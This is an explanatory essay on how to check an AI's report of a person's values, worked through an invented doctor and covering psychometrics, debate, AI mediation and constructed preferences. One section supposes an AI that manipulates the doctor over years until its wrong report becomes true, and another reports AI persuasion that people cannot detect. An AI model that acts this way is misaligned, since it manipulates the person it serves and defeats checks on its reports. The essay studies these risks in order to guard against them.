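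Inferring values from a person's own text avoids the need for a questionnaire. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* describes a system that breaks text into separate perceptions, assesses which values each reveals, and combines the results. Its developers applied it to people's blogs and report that it was more valid than earlier psychological tools. But different text-based tools can show almost no agreement. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) uses a multitrait-multimethod matrix to compare psychological profiles from two such tools, and finds that their measures of the same trait correlate at only 0.06 on average. The paper counts the equally low correlations between different traits somewhat in the tools' favor, on the grounds that neither tool confuses one trait with another, but random numbers would also produce correlations that low.

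Developers often validate a new measure by comparing it with an old one. *Value Portrait* (2025) describes the traditional procedure, in which researchers write new questions and check that the answers correlate with established questionnaires. In *AI and My Values* (2026), people chat casually with a language model that extracts their values, and they also complete Schwartz's questionnaire. If the two results agreed for Mara, the model would have recovered how she describes herself, but if she left respect out of both the chat and the questionnaire, the results could agree while both missed it.

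### People who know her well

Mara's colleagues see things she doesn't, such as her face when a consultant praises someone else. Campbell and Fiske include a study in which clinical psychologists rated themselves on 22 traits, and teammates and assessment staff rated them too. Self-ratings agreed moderately with teammates' ratings on visible traits, with correlations of 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.43 for talkativeness. The correlations were close to zero for being cool and aloof (0.02) and for being self-centred (−0.07).

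Teammates' and staff's ratings of self-centredness correlated at 0.30, which might suggest that both groups had noticed something the psychologists missed about themselves. But the staff had seen the teammates' ratings before making their own. The psychologists had also generally rated themselves favourably, which narrowed the range of their answers and lowered the correlations involving self-ratings. So the study shows that people and their teammates disagree about unflattering traits, but not who is right. Campbell and Fiske saw no general need to reinterpret the self-descriptions as symptoms of something else.

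The psychologist Simine Vazire has argued that people know more about their own anxieties and other inner states, while those around them can be better judges of traits that carry praise or blame. If so, Mara is the better source on whether criticism hurts her, and her colleagues may be better judges of whether she seeks admiration. It is harder for them to tell whether she wants admiration for its own sake or as a means to something else, because her efforts to win over a consultant would look the same to them in both cases.

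Informants are more useful if they have learned about Mara separately. Three colleagues who eat lunch together, and have all heard her say she presents only to teach, may be repeating her explanation. The hospital would do better to ask her sister, a current colleague and a colleague from her previous hospital, and to collect their answers before any of them sees the AI's list.

### Feelings and brain signals

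In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes studying what underlies people's words and choices. He suggests that human values are concepts the brain has linked to past rewards and now marks with good or bad feelings. An AI could map what a person finds rewarding, then work out which concepts have acquired those feelings.

Sotala's main reason is that choices don't reveal the mental processes behind them. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point to a tray with two treats or one with five, knowing that they would get the treats from the other tray. They often pointed to the five, so a record of their choices would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Wanting and liking also rely on distinct processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without the other. Sotala gives more weight to liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion,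 but he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This assumption is normative, so brain scans couldn't establish it.

Sotala's account offers a way to separate ends from means. He calls a value intrinsic if it keeps its appeal after losing its connection to the original reward, and instrumental if the appeal then fades. The scan-booking software removed one of these connections for Mara. If a consultant's praise still pleases her as much a year later, that is some evidence that she now wants it for its own sake.

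Measuring feelings on a single day would show much less. Feelings spread to whatever is associated with their source, as when someone attacked on a street comes to fear the street. If Mara's palms sweat when a consultant criticises her, she may fear losing his respect, or she may fear for a patient. Sotala acknowledges that his framework doesn't yet make novel predictions and that he hasn't considered the neuroscience in depth. For now, physiological signals are better for checking how strongly Mara reacts than for identifying what she wants.

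### Signs of lying

Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone can't reveal an irrational agent's goals, has proposed using signs of lying as another source of evidence. People often notice when someone claims a value he doesn't hold, because he hesitates or grimaces. *Using lying to detect human values* suggests training an AI to detect lies about facts, where researchers know the truth, and then applying it to statements about values. Armstrong reasons that people's models of their own values make those values feel like facts, so lying about them should produce the same signs. He states that this is a normative assumption.

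A commenter objects that people who claim values they obviously lack usually believe what they are saying. An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Mara doesn't want respect, a 25% chance that she wants it and knows it, and a 25% chance that she wants it and has deceived herself. The detector flags 70% of lies and 10% of sincere statements. If it flags her denial, the probability that she wants respect rises to

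(0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1) ÷ (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 80%

If it doesn't flag her denial, the probability falls only to 40%, because a self-deceived Mara passes as easily as an honest one. The 80% also depends on the 10% false-alarm rate, which may be much too low for an embarrassing question. An honest doctor might blush when a machine asks whether she craves admiration. Researchers could estimate the rate by asking embarrassing questions of fact, such as whether she has ever forgotten a patient's name.

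### When three sources share a mistake

Agreement is strong evidence for a hypothesis if the sources would probably disagree if it were false. Suppose Mara, her colleagues and a language model all say that she cares about helping patients and doesn't want respect. Each source gives this account 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If their errors are independent, all three will give it in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the cases where it is false.

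But they may all draw on the same flattering picture of doctors. Mara has absorbed it, her colleagues apply it to her, and the model learned it from what people write. Training can add to the problem. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, reports that models tend to favour universalism and benevolence over power and achievement, and that alignment training makes the values they express more uniform. In the table, each source's accuracy stays the same and only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

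| When the account is false, the sources err | Chance that all three give it anyway | Probability it is true once all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Separately | 2.7% | 96% |
| All together in 20% of cases, and otherwise separately | 20.2% | 78% |
| Always together | 30% | 75% |

If the sources also agree when the account is true, as in the bottom row, three provide exactly as much evidence as one. In the middle row, a shared mistake in only one case in five removes nearly all the benefit of the two extra sources.

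The difference matters when other evidence disagrees. In the earlier example of two equally useful shifts, Mara chose the visible one eight times out of ten, which was 6.9 times as probable if she wants respect. If the hospital treats its three sources as independent, the flattering account starts with odds of 27 to 1 and still has a probability of 80% after those choices. If it allows for the shared mistake in the middle row, the odds start at 3.6 to 1 and the probability falls to 34%, so the same evidence favours the AI's claim over Mara's denial.

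Choosing sources with different weaknesses therefore helps more than adding sources. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings as its main standard because model judges might share biases with the models they rate. Mara's human raters may be biased too, so the choices she makes in private are a better check. She may take a signed shift out of habit, but habit doesn't particularly tend to make her look selfless.

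The hospital could also estimate how often its sources are wrong together by asking them about unflattering facts it can check. Suppose its software records which doctors look up their own patient-satisfaction ranking every week. For each doctor who does, the hospital asks the doctor, their colleagues and a language model whether the doctor has this habit. If the three sources each erred independently 30% of the time, all three would wrongly say no for about 3 in 100 of these doctors. If they actually do so for 20 in 100, the hospital should use a similar rate in its calculations about respect, assuming people misdescribe their goals in roughly the way they misdescribe their habits.

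## Can reflection, deliberation or AI assistance make human judgement good enough?

In the tests so far, Mara's verdict on her list is one fallible source among several. Another approach is to improve the verdict by giving her time to think, other people to talk to, or an AI that points out what she has missed. But this help could change her answer for reasons unrelated to whether the list is right.

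### Adjusting principles and cases until they fit

Reflective equilibrium, a term from the philosopher John Rawls, is a way of working out one's ethical beliefs. A person states her general principles and her judgements about particular cases, looks for conflicts, and revises whichever she is less sure of. She then tries new cases and stops when nothing more needs to change.

Mara could apply this to the item she rejected. She starts from the principle that she doesn't care what her colleagues think of her, and considers three cases:

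- A colleague takes the credit for a diagnosis she made. The patient recovers either way, but she would mind.
- A consultant whose judgement she distrusts praises her in a meeting. She wouldn't care.
- She could protect her reputation by hiding a mistake that might harm a patient. She would admit the mistake.

The first case conflicts with her principle. The other two suggest that the AI's wording, "to be respected by colleagues", is too broad and needs a weight. She could restore the fit in several ways:

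- She wants the respect of colleagues whose judgement she trusts, though less than she wants to help patients.
- She wants to be a good doctor, and takes those colleagues' respect as evidence that she is one.
- She minds about credit, but regards this as vanity and doesn't count it among her goals.

A fourth case would help show whether Mara values respect only as evidence of good work. Suppose the hospital's records proved to her that she is an excellent doctor, but her colleagues would never see them. If she would still mind what they thought, she probably values their respect as more than evidence. She could still call this want vanity, because that is a judgement about which of her wants should count as goals.

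She could also keep her original principle by deciding that she minds the stolen credit only because it is unfair. Reflective equilibrium makes a person's views consistent, but consistent views can still be wrong. The views she reaches this way are therefore weak evidence of what drives her behaviour, though better evidence of what she would endorse on reflection.

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* uses the same term for the answer someone would give if she had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time. Irving and Askell aren't sure that this is well defined for real people, and they expect disagreements to remain even under these conditions. Nobody can give Mara unlimited time, so practical methods rely on interviews, discussion and AI help.

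### Voting on which value is wiser

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman combine an interview with a vote in their paper *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding those that are merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend needs one that is open and wants one that suits an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion counts as a value.

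They tried the method on 500 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. An interviewer built on GPT-4 asked what mattered in answering it. If the participant replied with a slogan, the interviewer asked about personal experiences or people they admired. It then wrote a "values card" listing what the participant pays attention to.

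Participants next read three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which someone moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, and these arrows make up a moral graph. The researchers ranked the values using PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, which places a value higher if arrows lead to it from other highly ranked values.

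The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The graph had 85 values, 100 arrows and only one small cycle (a set of arrows that leads back to where it started). Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position. The value most often named by women with experience of the abortion decision rose in the PageRank ranking as more people took part, but fell slightly in a simple vote count.

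The near absence of cycles is encouraging, because people with opposed politics could easily have produced many. But the researchers had GPT-4 write each story so that the change looked like a plausible gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing some participants the reverse story would test for this. Suppose 75% approve when a doctor moves from seeking admiration to earning trust. If only 20% approve of the reverse, participants are judging the values, but if 70% do, they are mostly judging the storytelling.

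The interview could help Mara, because the chatbot asks whether each thing she attends to matters in itself. But it relies on her answers, and people are often wrong about why they do things. The vote is less relevant to her list. If most doctors think earning trust is wiser than seeking admiration, Mara learns what they think she should want, but she may still want admiration.

### An AI mediator

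Groups can also deliberate about a shared question. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the UK. In groups of about five, people privately wrote their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system then picked the statements predicted to do best in a ranked-choice election. Members ranked these, criticised the winner, and ranked revised versions.

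Members preferred the machine's statements to those of trained human mediators 56% of the time. They preferred the revised statements to the originals in about two-thirds of cases. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, grew by about eight points after mediation. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, agreement didn't change.

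The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly, in which 200 people representative of the UK population discussed the same nine questions in separate groups. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of them. Support for reducing the number of people in prison, for example, rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't move. The groups could have moved the same way because deliberation brought out something they shared, or because the mediator they all used pushed them in one direction. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards whichever side the machine's statements favoured, and found no significant relationship. But they measured only where each statement fell on a scale from disagreement to agreement, which could miss a statement that falls in the middle but gives one side better arguments.

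Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) draws on several critics to argue that endorsement isn't enough, and that participants must be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that people still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and explores having AI representatives deliberate for them. An AI representative wouldn't help check Mara's list, because it would first need an accurate account of what she wants.

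An AI mediator trained to maximise endorsement finds statements that people can accept, which may not be true of them. If it asked a group of doctors to agree on what doctors want, they might favour a statement that left out the desire for status because it was more flattering.

### Debate and critique

In AI debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a person judges which was more truthful and useful. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a traveller choosing a holiday. One AI recommends Bali, and the other objects that her passport won't arrive in time. The first replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. She didn't have to think of the passport problem herself, but she can check what each AI says about it. The hope is that true answers win when both AIs argue well, because each can expose the other's false claims.

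An AI-written critique is simpler. A second AI lists possible errors in the first one's report, and a person checks them. Both methods work best when a large claim breaks down into smaller ones that the person can check, since she then needs to examine only the disputed steps. Much of the case for Mara's rejected item breaks down in this way:

| Part of the hypothesis | What a critic might say | How to check it |
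|---|---|---|
| Mara volunteers to present unusually often | Her head of department usually asked her to | Read the emails |
| She will choose signed shifts over anonymous ones | The AI wrote this prediction after seeing her choices | Check the dates, then offer more shifts |
| She ranks her patients above her family | Another page of the report ranks her family first | Compare the two pages |
| She wants respect for its own sake | She wants it as proof that she is a good doctor | Remove that use of respect if possible, then rely on judgement |

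The last row is different because the hospital can never be sure it has removed every use of respect. A debate can bring up uses that nobody had considered, and each becomes a smaller question to test. But once the AIs run out of new uses, Mara has nothing left to look up, and the AI with the more appealing description of her may win.

Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying a judge's existing response to her own biases. Debate helps a judge who corrects her biases when someone points them out, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms her biases will reward the AI that reinforces them. Irving and Askell suggest, as an intuition, that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability. Mara could be well above that threshold for disputes about her calendar but below it for disputes about her vanity.

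According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), debate is one of several methods that have performed as well as training on correct answers, without using any. But researchers could establish this only because their test questions had known correct answers. Similar success on the first three rows of the table would be believable because the hospital could spot-check it, but nobody can check the last row that way.

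### Drawing out what a model already knows

An AI assistant that learned from human ratings may have learned people's mistakes too. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, avoid this by drawing out a model's own judgements without human labels. Their method looks for the set of true/false labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

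The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts. Suppose a model labels "honesty is more harmless than lying" and "writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on the tests" as true. Each label makes the other more predictable, because the model treats both claims as examples of the same idea. The second term counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. This stops the method from labelling every claim true.

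The search starts with about eight random labels. It then adds or revises labels one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it.

The method was 90.9% accurate on questions about common misconceptions, compared with 92.0% for training on the correct answers. On checking solutions to maths problems, the figures were 77.0% and 78.1%. The method did better than training on ordinary human ratings at judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful and harmless (68.0% against 65.5%). It scored about 80% at identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, while people scored 60%. So a model can judge some things about people more accurately than people can.

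To show where the method fails, Wen and colleagues invented a person who loves poems about the sun. The model's choices between pairs of poems matched this person's taste no more often than chance, because its concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. They conclude that the method can draw out only concepts already "salient" to the model, and add that people must still check whether the model's concept matches the one they intended.

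Mara's particular mix of goals may be more like the taste for sun poems than like arithmetic. If a model labelled 200 claims about her preferences, the labels could be perfectly coherent but wrongly describe her as a doctor who lives for her patients. Giving the model her records would help, but several explanations of those records might be equally coherent. As with reflective equilibrium, coherence doesn't guarantee correctness. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* treats debate as a related way of making a model's answers cohere, so using both methods on the same model gives less independent evidence than it appears to.

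### When the assistant supplies the answer

An assistant might persuade Mara to agree instead of helping her judge. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the studies of political attitudes, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after talking. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had researched the issues and could win bonuses. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

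The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides, about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. People were also very bad at noticing false claims. Their feeling that a partner had lied had a correlation of 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

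These AIs had instructions to persuade, and they argued about policies rather than people's own goals. Mara may be harder to persuade about her own goals because she knows them so well. But an assistant whose developers reward it for agreement could learn to persuade without being told to, and she would be unlikely to notice if some of its claims about her were false.

If it persuaded her to accept wrong lists almost as readily as right ones, her "yes" would be no better evidence that a list is right than her "yes" to a vague list.

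### Changing the person to fit the report

A persuasive AI could also make a false report true. Suppose the AI wrongly reports that Mara wants respect, and it also plans her rota. It nominates her for awards, schedules her alongside senior colleagues and passes on their compliments. After three years, she does want respect for its own sake. She now chooses signed shifts, her colleagues notice the change, and she sincerely accepts the report after long reflection. Every test now supports the report because the AI has changed what Mara wants.

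An AI whose objective is to give people whatever they want may have no reason to avoid this, because its objective stays the same and the new Mara gets what she wants. It might even have a reason to steer her towards goals that are easy to satisfy.

A ban on influencing a user's values would be impractical, because any useful assistant influences the person it helps. Her teachers, colleagues and favourite books have shaped her values too, and we don't usually think she would be more herself without them. A narrower ban on lies, threats and addictive rewards would exclude the worst methods but leave the AI many gentle ones. We could instead score the report against the values she had before the AI arrived, as in the proposal to train AIs on simulated users. But a record of those values will get out of date as she changes for good reasons, and it may not cover choices she had never faced.

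The hospital can at least measure how much the reports change what doctors want. Suppose 200 doctors agree to take part, and the AI thinks each is equally likely to want respect. A random half receive a report that includes respect, and the others receive one that leaves it out. A year later, someone who doesn't know which report each doctor received tests whether that doctor wants respect. If 60% of the first group do and 40% of the second, the reports have produced a 20-point difference. The hospital should then give little weight to agreement that appears only after a doctor has read a report.

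### Testing whether reflection converges

Before relying on assisted reflection for Mara, the hospital could try it on other doctors whose lists include respect. Each doctor says whether she accepts the item, then hears one assistant argue for it and another argue against it. Chance decides which goes first, and both have the same word limit, since a longer message could win by volume. These invented results show two ways the trial might turn out:

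| Doctor's first answer | Side she heard first | Accept after reflection, result A | Accept after reflection, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | For | 72% | 95% |
| Accepted | Against | 68% | 60% |
| Rejected | For | 66% | 45% |
| Rejected | Against | 62% | 10% |

In result A, changing the order moves the final figure by 4 points, and doctors who started on opposite sides end up only 6 points apart, so reflection has brought them together. In result B, changing the order moves the figure by 35 points, and doctors who started on opposite sides end up 50 points apart, so a doctor's verdict depends mostly on where she began and whom she heard first.

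The hospital should also have some doctors reflect without an AI. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) describes a suitable design in which, before discussing a policy, people reflect with an AI, follow written instructions for reflecting, or do neither. Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the assistant from the effect of thinking about the question.

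Asking people again later helps to separate lasting conclusions from temporary persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants to rate the policies again five to ten months after the conversations, and the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a doctor's new view of her goals disappears as quickly, the hospital should be wary of it. But people forget good reasons as well as bad ones, so the hospital could ask her once without a reminder and again after she has reread the reasons she wrote down at the time.

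Even result A wouldn't prove that the doctors had converged on the truth. Both assistants might share a mistaken view of doctors and lead everyone to it. The hospital could check for this by including questions about habits that it can verify in its records, as it did when checking whether Mara's other sources shared a mistake. Similar percentages can also hide effects on individual doctors, because hearing one side first might push some towards accepting the item and others towards rejecting it.

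Mara herself can go through the procedure with a fresh mind only once. If she hears the case for respect first, nobody can find out what she would have concluded after hearing the other side first, because she would begin a second session with her conclusions from the first. Result A would give the hospital some reason to think the order didn't matter much for her, while result B would give it a reason to distrust her verdict.

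Doctors might still disagree even if the assistants were honest and every doctor knew the facts. One doctor might conclude that she wants the respect of people she trusts, and another with the same history might conclude that the wish is vanity. If each has considered the other's reasons and her own view still fits all her judgements, more reflection may not bring them closer.

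## What can be validated if there is no fact about what people ultimately want?

When two well-informed doctors still disagree after careful reflection, one of them may be wrong. Or reflection may have formed their goals instead of uncovering them, in which case there is no fact for either to get wrong. If reflection also forms Mara's goals, no test can show that the AI's list matches what she ultimately wants. The hospital then has to decide what else it can check about the list or how the AI produced it.

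### Preferences that depend on the question

People often form a preference while answering a question about it, according to research that Slovic reviews in *The Construction of Preference*. In one experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets like this one:

- an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

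Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and the gamblers chose them about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, 88% asked more for the one with the big prize, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

Anyone who sticks to both answers is easy to exploit. Suppose a gambler prefers the safer bet but prices it at 8 chips and the riskier one at 12. An experimenter could sell her the riskier bet for 12, let her swap it for the safer one, and buy that back for 8. She would be 4 chips poorer and have no bet.

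The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people might behave oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted in their own experiment. Later work suggests that naming a price draws attention to the sums of money in a bet. When the prizes were non-monetary, such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

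Similar reversals occur when people weigh money against lives. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

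Questions about Mara's goals could have the same problem. Suppose she chooses a job that pays £70,000 and leaves four evenings a week free over one that pays £90,000 and leaves two. Her choice implies that the two extra evenings are worth at least £20,000 a year to her. But if the hospital asks what salary would make the busier job just as attractive, she might say £82,000, which implies that they are worth £12,000. An AI that learned from her choices would give her family more weight than one that learned from the salaries she named, and we couldn't tell from her answers which AI is right.

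Slovic thinks the research on preferences best supports the view of the third umpire in an old baseball story. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." In line with this view, Slovic and two colleagues have compared people who design surveys of environmental values to architects, who build something defensible, rather than to archaeologists, who uncover what is already there. Lichtenstein and Slovic's later book, *The Construction of Preference*, asks whether people know what they want or put it together from whatever cues are available.

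Some of this instability may come from unfamiliar tasks. Experimenters eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where people faced the same bets repeatedly, saw the results, and lost a lot of money by being inconsistent. The participants may have discovered what they had wanted all along or just learned to give consistent answers to avoid losing money, and their behaviour doesn't show which.

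### Is there a rational person inside?

Many economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what a person would have chosen without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this often assumes consistent underlying preferences that nobody has shown to exist. They describe an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and said what they would sell it for. The median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

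One popular answer comes from *Nudge*, in which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein say that people make bad decisions that they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this idea on an imaginary man called Joe, who takes either cake or fruit, depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all the published information in the world.

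SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would benefit his health. He also knows that an item's place on the counter doesn't make it more valuable. But he may still not know how much pleasure a given amount of health is worth. If nothing else settles the question, he breaks no rule of sound reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does. A theorist could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, but SuperReasoner would then have to invent a ranking, and it would be hard to argue that Joe had it all along.

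Infante and colleagues conclude that economists who purify preferences are imagining an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has explained how this agent reasons. Infante and colleagues do accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when a customer pays more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing. Mara's misjudgement of her paperwork is probably a mistake of this kind. Her wish for respect may be more like the cake. Even if she remembered every presentation she gave and how she felt afterwards, she might still not know whether enjoying admiration makes it one of her goals.

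The cafeteria example starts from the assumption that Joe's reasons don't settle what he wants, and shows that better reasoning wouldn't settle it either. It therefore doesn't prove that there is no fact about what he wants, but it shifts the burden of proof to those who claim that a hidden ranking exists.

Purification may also be possible without an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. An economist could then make Joe's preferences coherent without claiming that he has a perfect reasoner inside him. But there may be several ways to make them coherent, just as Mara had several ways to reconcile her principle about colleagues with her annoyance over a stolen diagnosis.

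### What stays the same in every context

Preferences can depend on context for good reasons. Mara may be blunt with a junior doctor who gets a dose wrong, but gentle with him in the week his father dies. She could state a rule that covers both cases, and a goal hypothesis could include it. Other influences are harder to justify. Infante and colleagues describe office workers who chose snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often, regardless of what time the snack would arrive.

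Defenders of stable core values can accept all this evidence. How much Mara values a free evening may vary with the wording of the question, but she will want her patients to recover however she is asked. Schwartz's values also ranked in much the same order across dozens of cultural groups, which would be surprising if people made up their values from scratch each time. But the goals that are most stable across contexts also tend to be the ones that almost any doctor has. The hospital can't learn from them how Mara weighs her patients against her family, which is where it most needs the AI's help.

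The economists Bernheim and Rangel suggest relying on a person's preferences where they stay the same when irrelevant details change, and accepting ambiguity elsewhere. Suppose the hospital gives Mara 40 comparisons, each in several equivalent forms, and her answer stays the same across every form for 28 of them. The AI's list can be right or wrong about those 28. For the other 12, the best report may be that she has no settled preference. A list that gets 25 of the 28 right and leaves the 12 open is better than one that gets 25 of the 28 right but gives confident answers to all 40.

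If respect is among the twelve, the AI was wrong to claim it as a goal, and Mara was wrong to rule it out. But the claim that she has no settled preference is also a hypothesis. More familiar examples or better questions might get a consistent answer from her, so the hospital should treat the twelve as open for now.

### What she would want if she knew more

There might still be a fact about what Mara would want if she were better informed. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the fridge. You find none and bring him lemonade, because he would want that if he could see inside. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes asking what a person would judge if she knew more facts, considered more arguments, and understood and controlled herself better.

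Arbital uses the result to define what is right, but it could also define what Mara ultimately wants. There would then be a correct answer even if nobody knew it, just as there is a correct number of apples on a table even if nobody has counted them or someone has miscounted. Giving her a pill that altered her opinions wouldn't change the answer, because the definition starts from her mind as it is now. For the same reason, an AI couldn't make its original report true by spending three years teaching her to love admiration.

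The philosophers John Harsanyi and Peter Railton developed related theories, in which what is good for a person is determined by an ideal adviser, a fully informed version of herself. All these accounts have to say which changes count as improvements. An argument might change Mara's mind because it is sound or because it exploits a quirk of her brain, and Arbital proposes to separate the two by conditions that she would endorse. But if her endorsement depends on how someone explains the conditions, the same question arises about the explanation. It is also unclear which part of her should gain more self-control, since the part that enjoys praise could learn to silence the part that finds it vain, or the reverse.

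In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible or would have authority over anyone. To compare the lives open to Mara, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. Sobel argued that one mind may be unable to hold all this knowledge at once. For example, part of the appeal of life in a remote village might come from never having known anything else, and someone who remembered being a famous surgeon couldn't experience that. If the adviser tried the lives one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. Erasing the adviser's memory after each life would avoid this, but she would need all the memories back to compare the lives.

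Rosati objects that an adviser able to appreciate so many ways of living might have little in common with Mara. Mara could then reasonably ask why the adviser's preferences should determine what is good for her.

These objections are much weaker against modest improvements. Telling Mara that her head of department requested most of her presentations doesn't turn her into someone else, and her reaction is still useful. The further the hospital extends her knowledge, the more its answer depends on how it chooses to extend it. Nobody can carry out the full extrapolation, so even if it has a definite result, the hospital can't use that result to check the AI's list.

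### Learning goals or defining them

Stuart Armstrong's *Learning values, or defining them?* separates questions of fact from questions of definition. Whether there is a teapot in space between the orbits of Earth and Mars is a question of fact, because there is an answer even though we can't search thoroughly enough to be sure of it. His example of a question of definition is whether Argentina really beat England in the 1986 World Cup, when Diego Maradona scored one of Argentina's goals with his hand and the referee allowed it. We know everything relevant, and the answer depends on whether winning means getting the official result or winning within the rules.

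Armstrong argues that most researchers who propose value learning methods treat human goals like the teapot. They claim that people have a true reward R and offer a procedure P for finding it, but they supply only P. When P gives a strange answer, researchers who believe in R try to make P more rational so that it will converge on R. If P is all they have, they should ask whether it is a good definition of human values, just as a football association might ask whether it can accept an official result that depends on a foul the referee missed. Armstrong recommends this change of focus even if R exists, because it is very hard to make a method converge on something nobody has defined.

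If the hospital chooses a definition of Mara's goals, it can validate both the AI's predictions and the definition itself. Suppose it defines her goals as whatever she accepts after three interviews, with a coin toss deciding which arguments she hears first. The hospital can then score the AI's list of goals against the ones she accepts. A high score would show that the AI can predict the outcome of the interviews. The hospital would still need to check whether the interviews are a good way to define her goals.

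The hospital could investigate that question by rewording the interviews to see whether the results change, or by having a second AI try to steer them. It could check whether the interviews correct errors that nearly everyone would recognise, such as Mara's misjudgement of her paperwork. Before showing Mara the result, it could also explain the procedure and ask whether she accepts it, so that she can't reject it just because she dislikes the answer.

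No single test is enough. If a procedure returns "relieve suffering" for every doctor, its answer stays the same however anyone words the questions, and nobody can manipulate it, but the hospital learns nothing about Mara in particular. The hospital has to decide how much stability to give up for a more informative answer, and that decision is also a value judgement.

### Two people agree on an exchange rate

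Some comparisons may have no correct answer until people agree on one. In *Accommodation dynamics for comparing utilities with others*, Narens and Skyrms (2018) consider Adam, who offers to wash the dishes because he thinks Eve hates the job more than he does. Standard utility theory gives each of them a scale of preferences, but the unit on each scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so the theory can't be used to tell whose dislike is greater.

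Adam can still have an opinion, which they express as an exchange rate:

a = [u(Eve's best) − u(Eve's worst)] ÷ [u(Adam's best) − u(Adam's worst)]

Here u is Adam's scale, extended to cover outcomes for Eve. If his rate, a, is 1, he thinks the difference between her best and worst outcomes matters as much as the difference between his own. Eve has her own rate, e, for the same comparison. When they notice they disagree, they talk and adjust their rates.

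Narens and Skyrms prove that the rates will meet under quite general conditions. Suppose each round of talking turns a gap of d into a gap of f(d), where f is continuous, f(d) is smaller than d whenever d is above zero, and f(0) is zero. The gap keeps shrinking but can't go below zero, so it must approach some limit. Because f is continuous, that limit must be a gap that f leaves unchanged, and the only such gap is zero.

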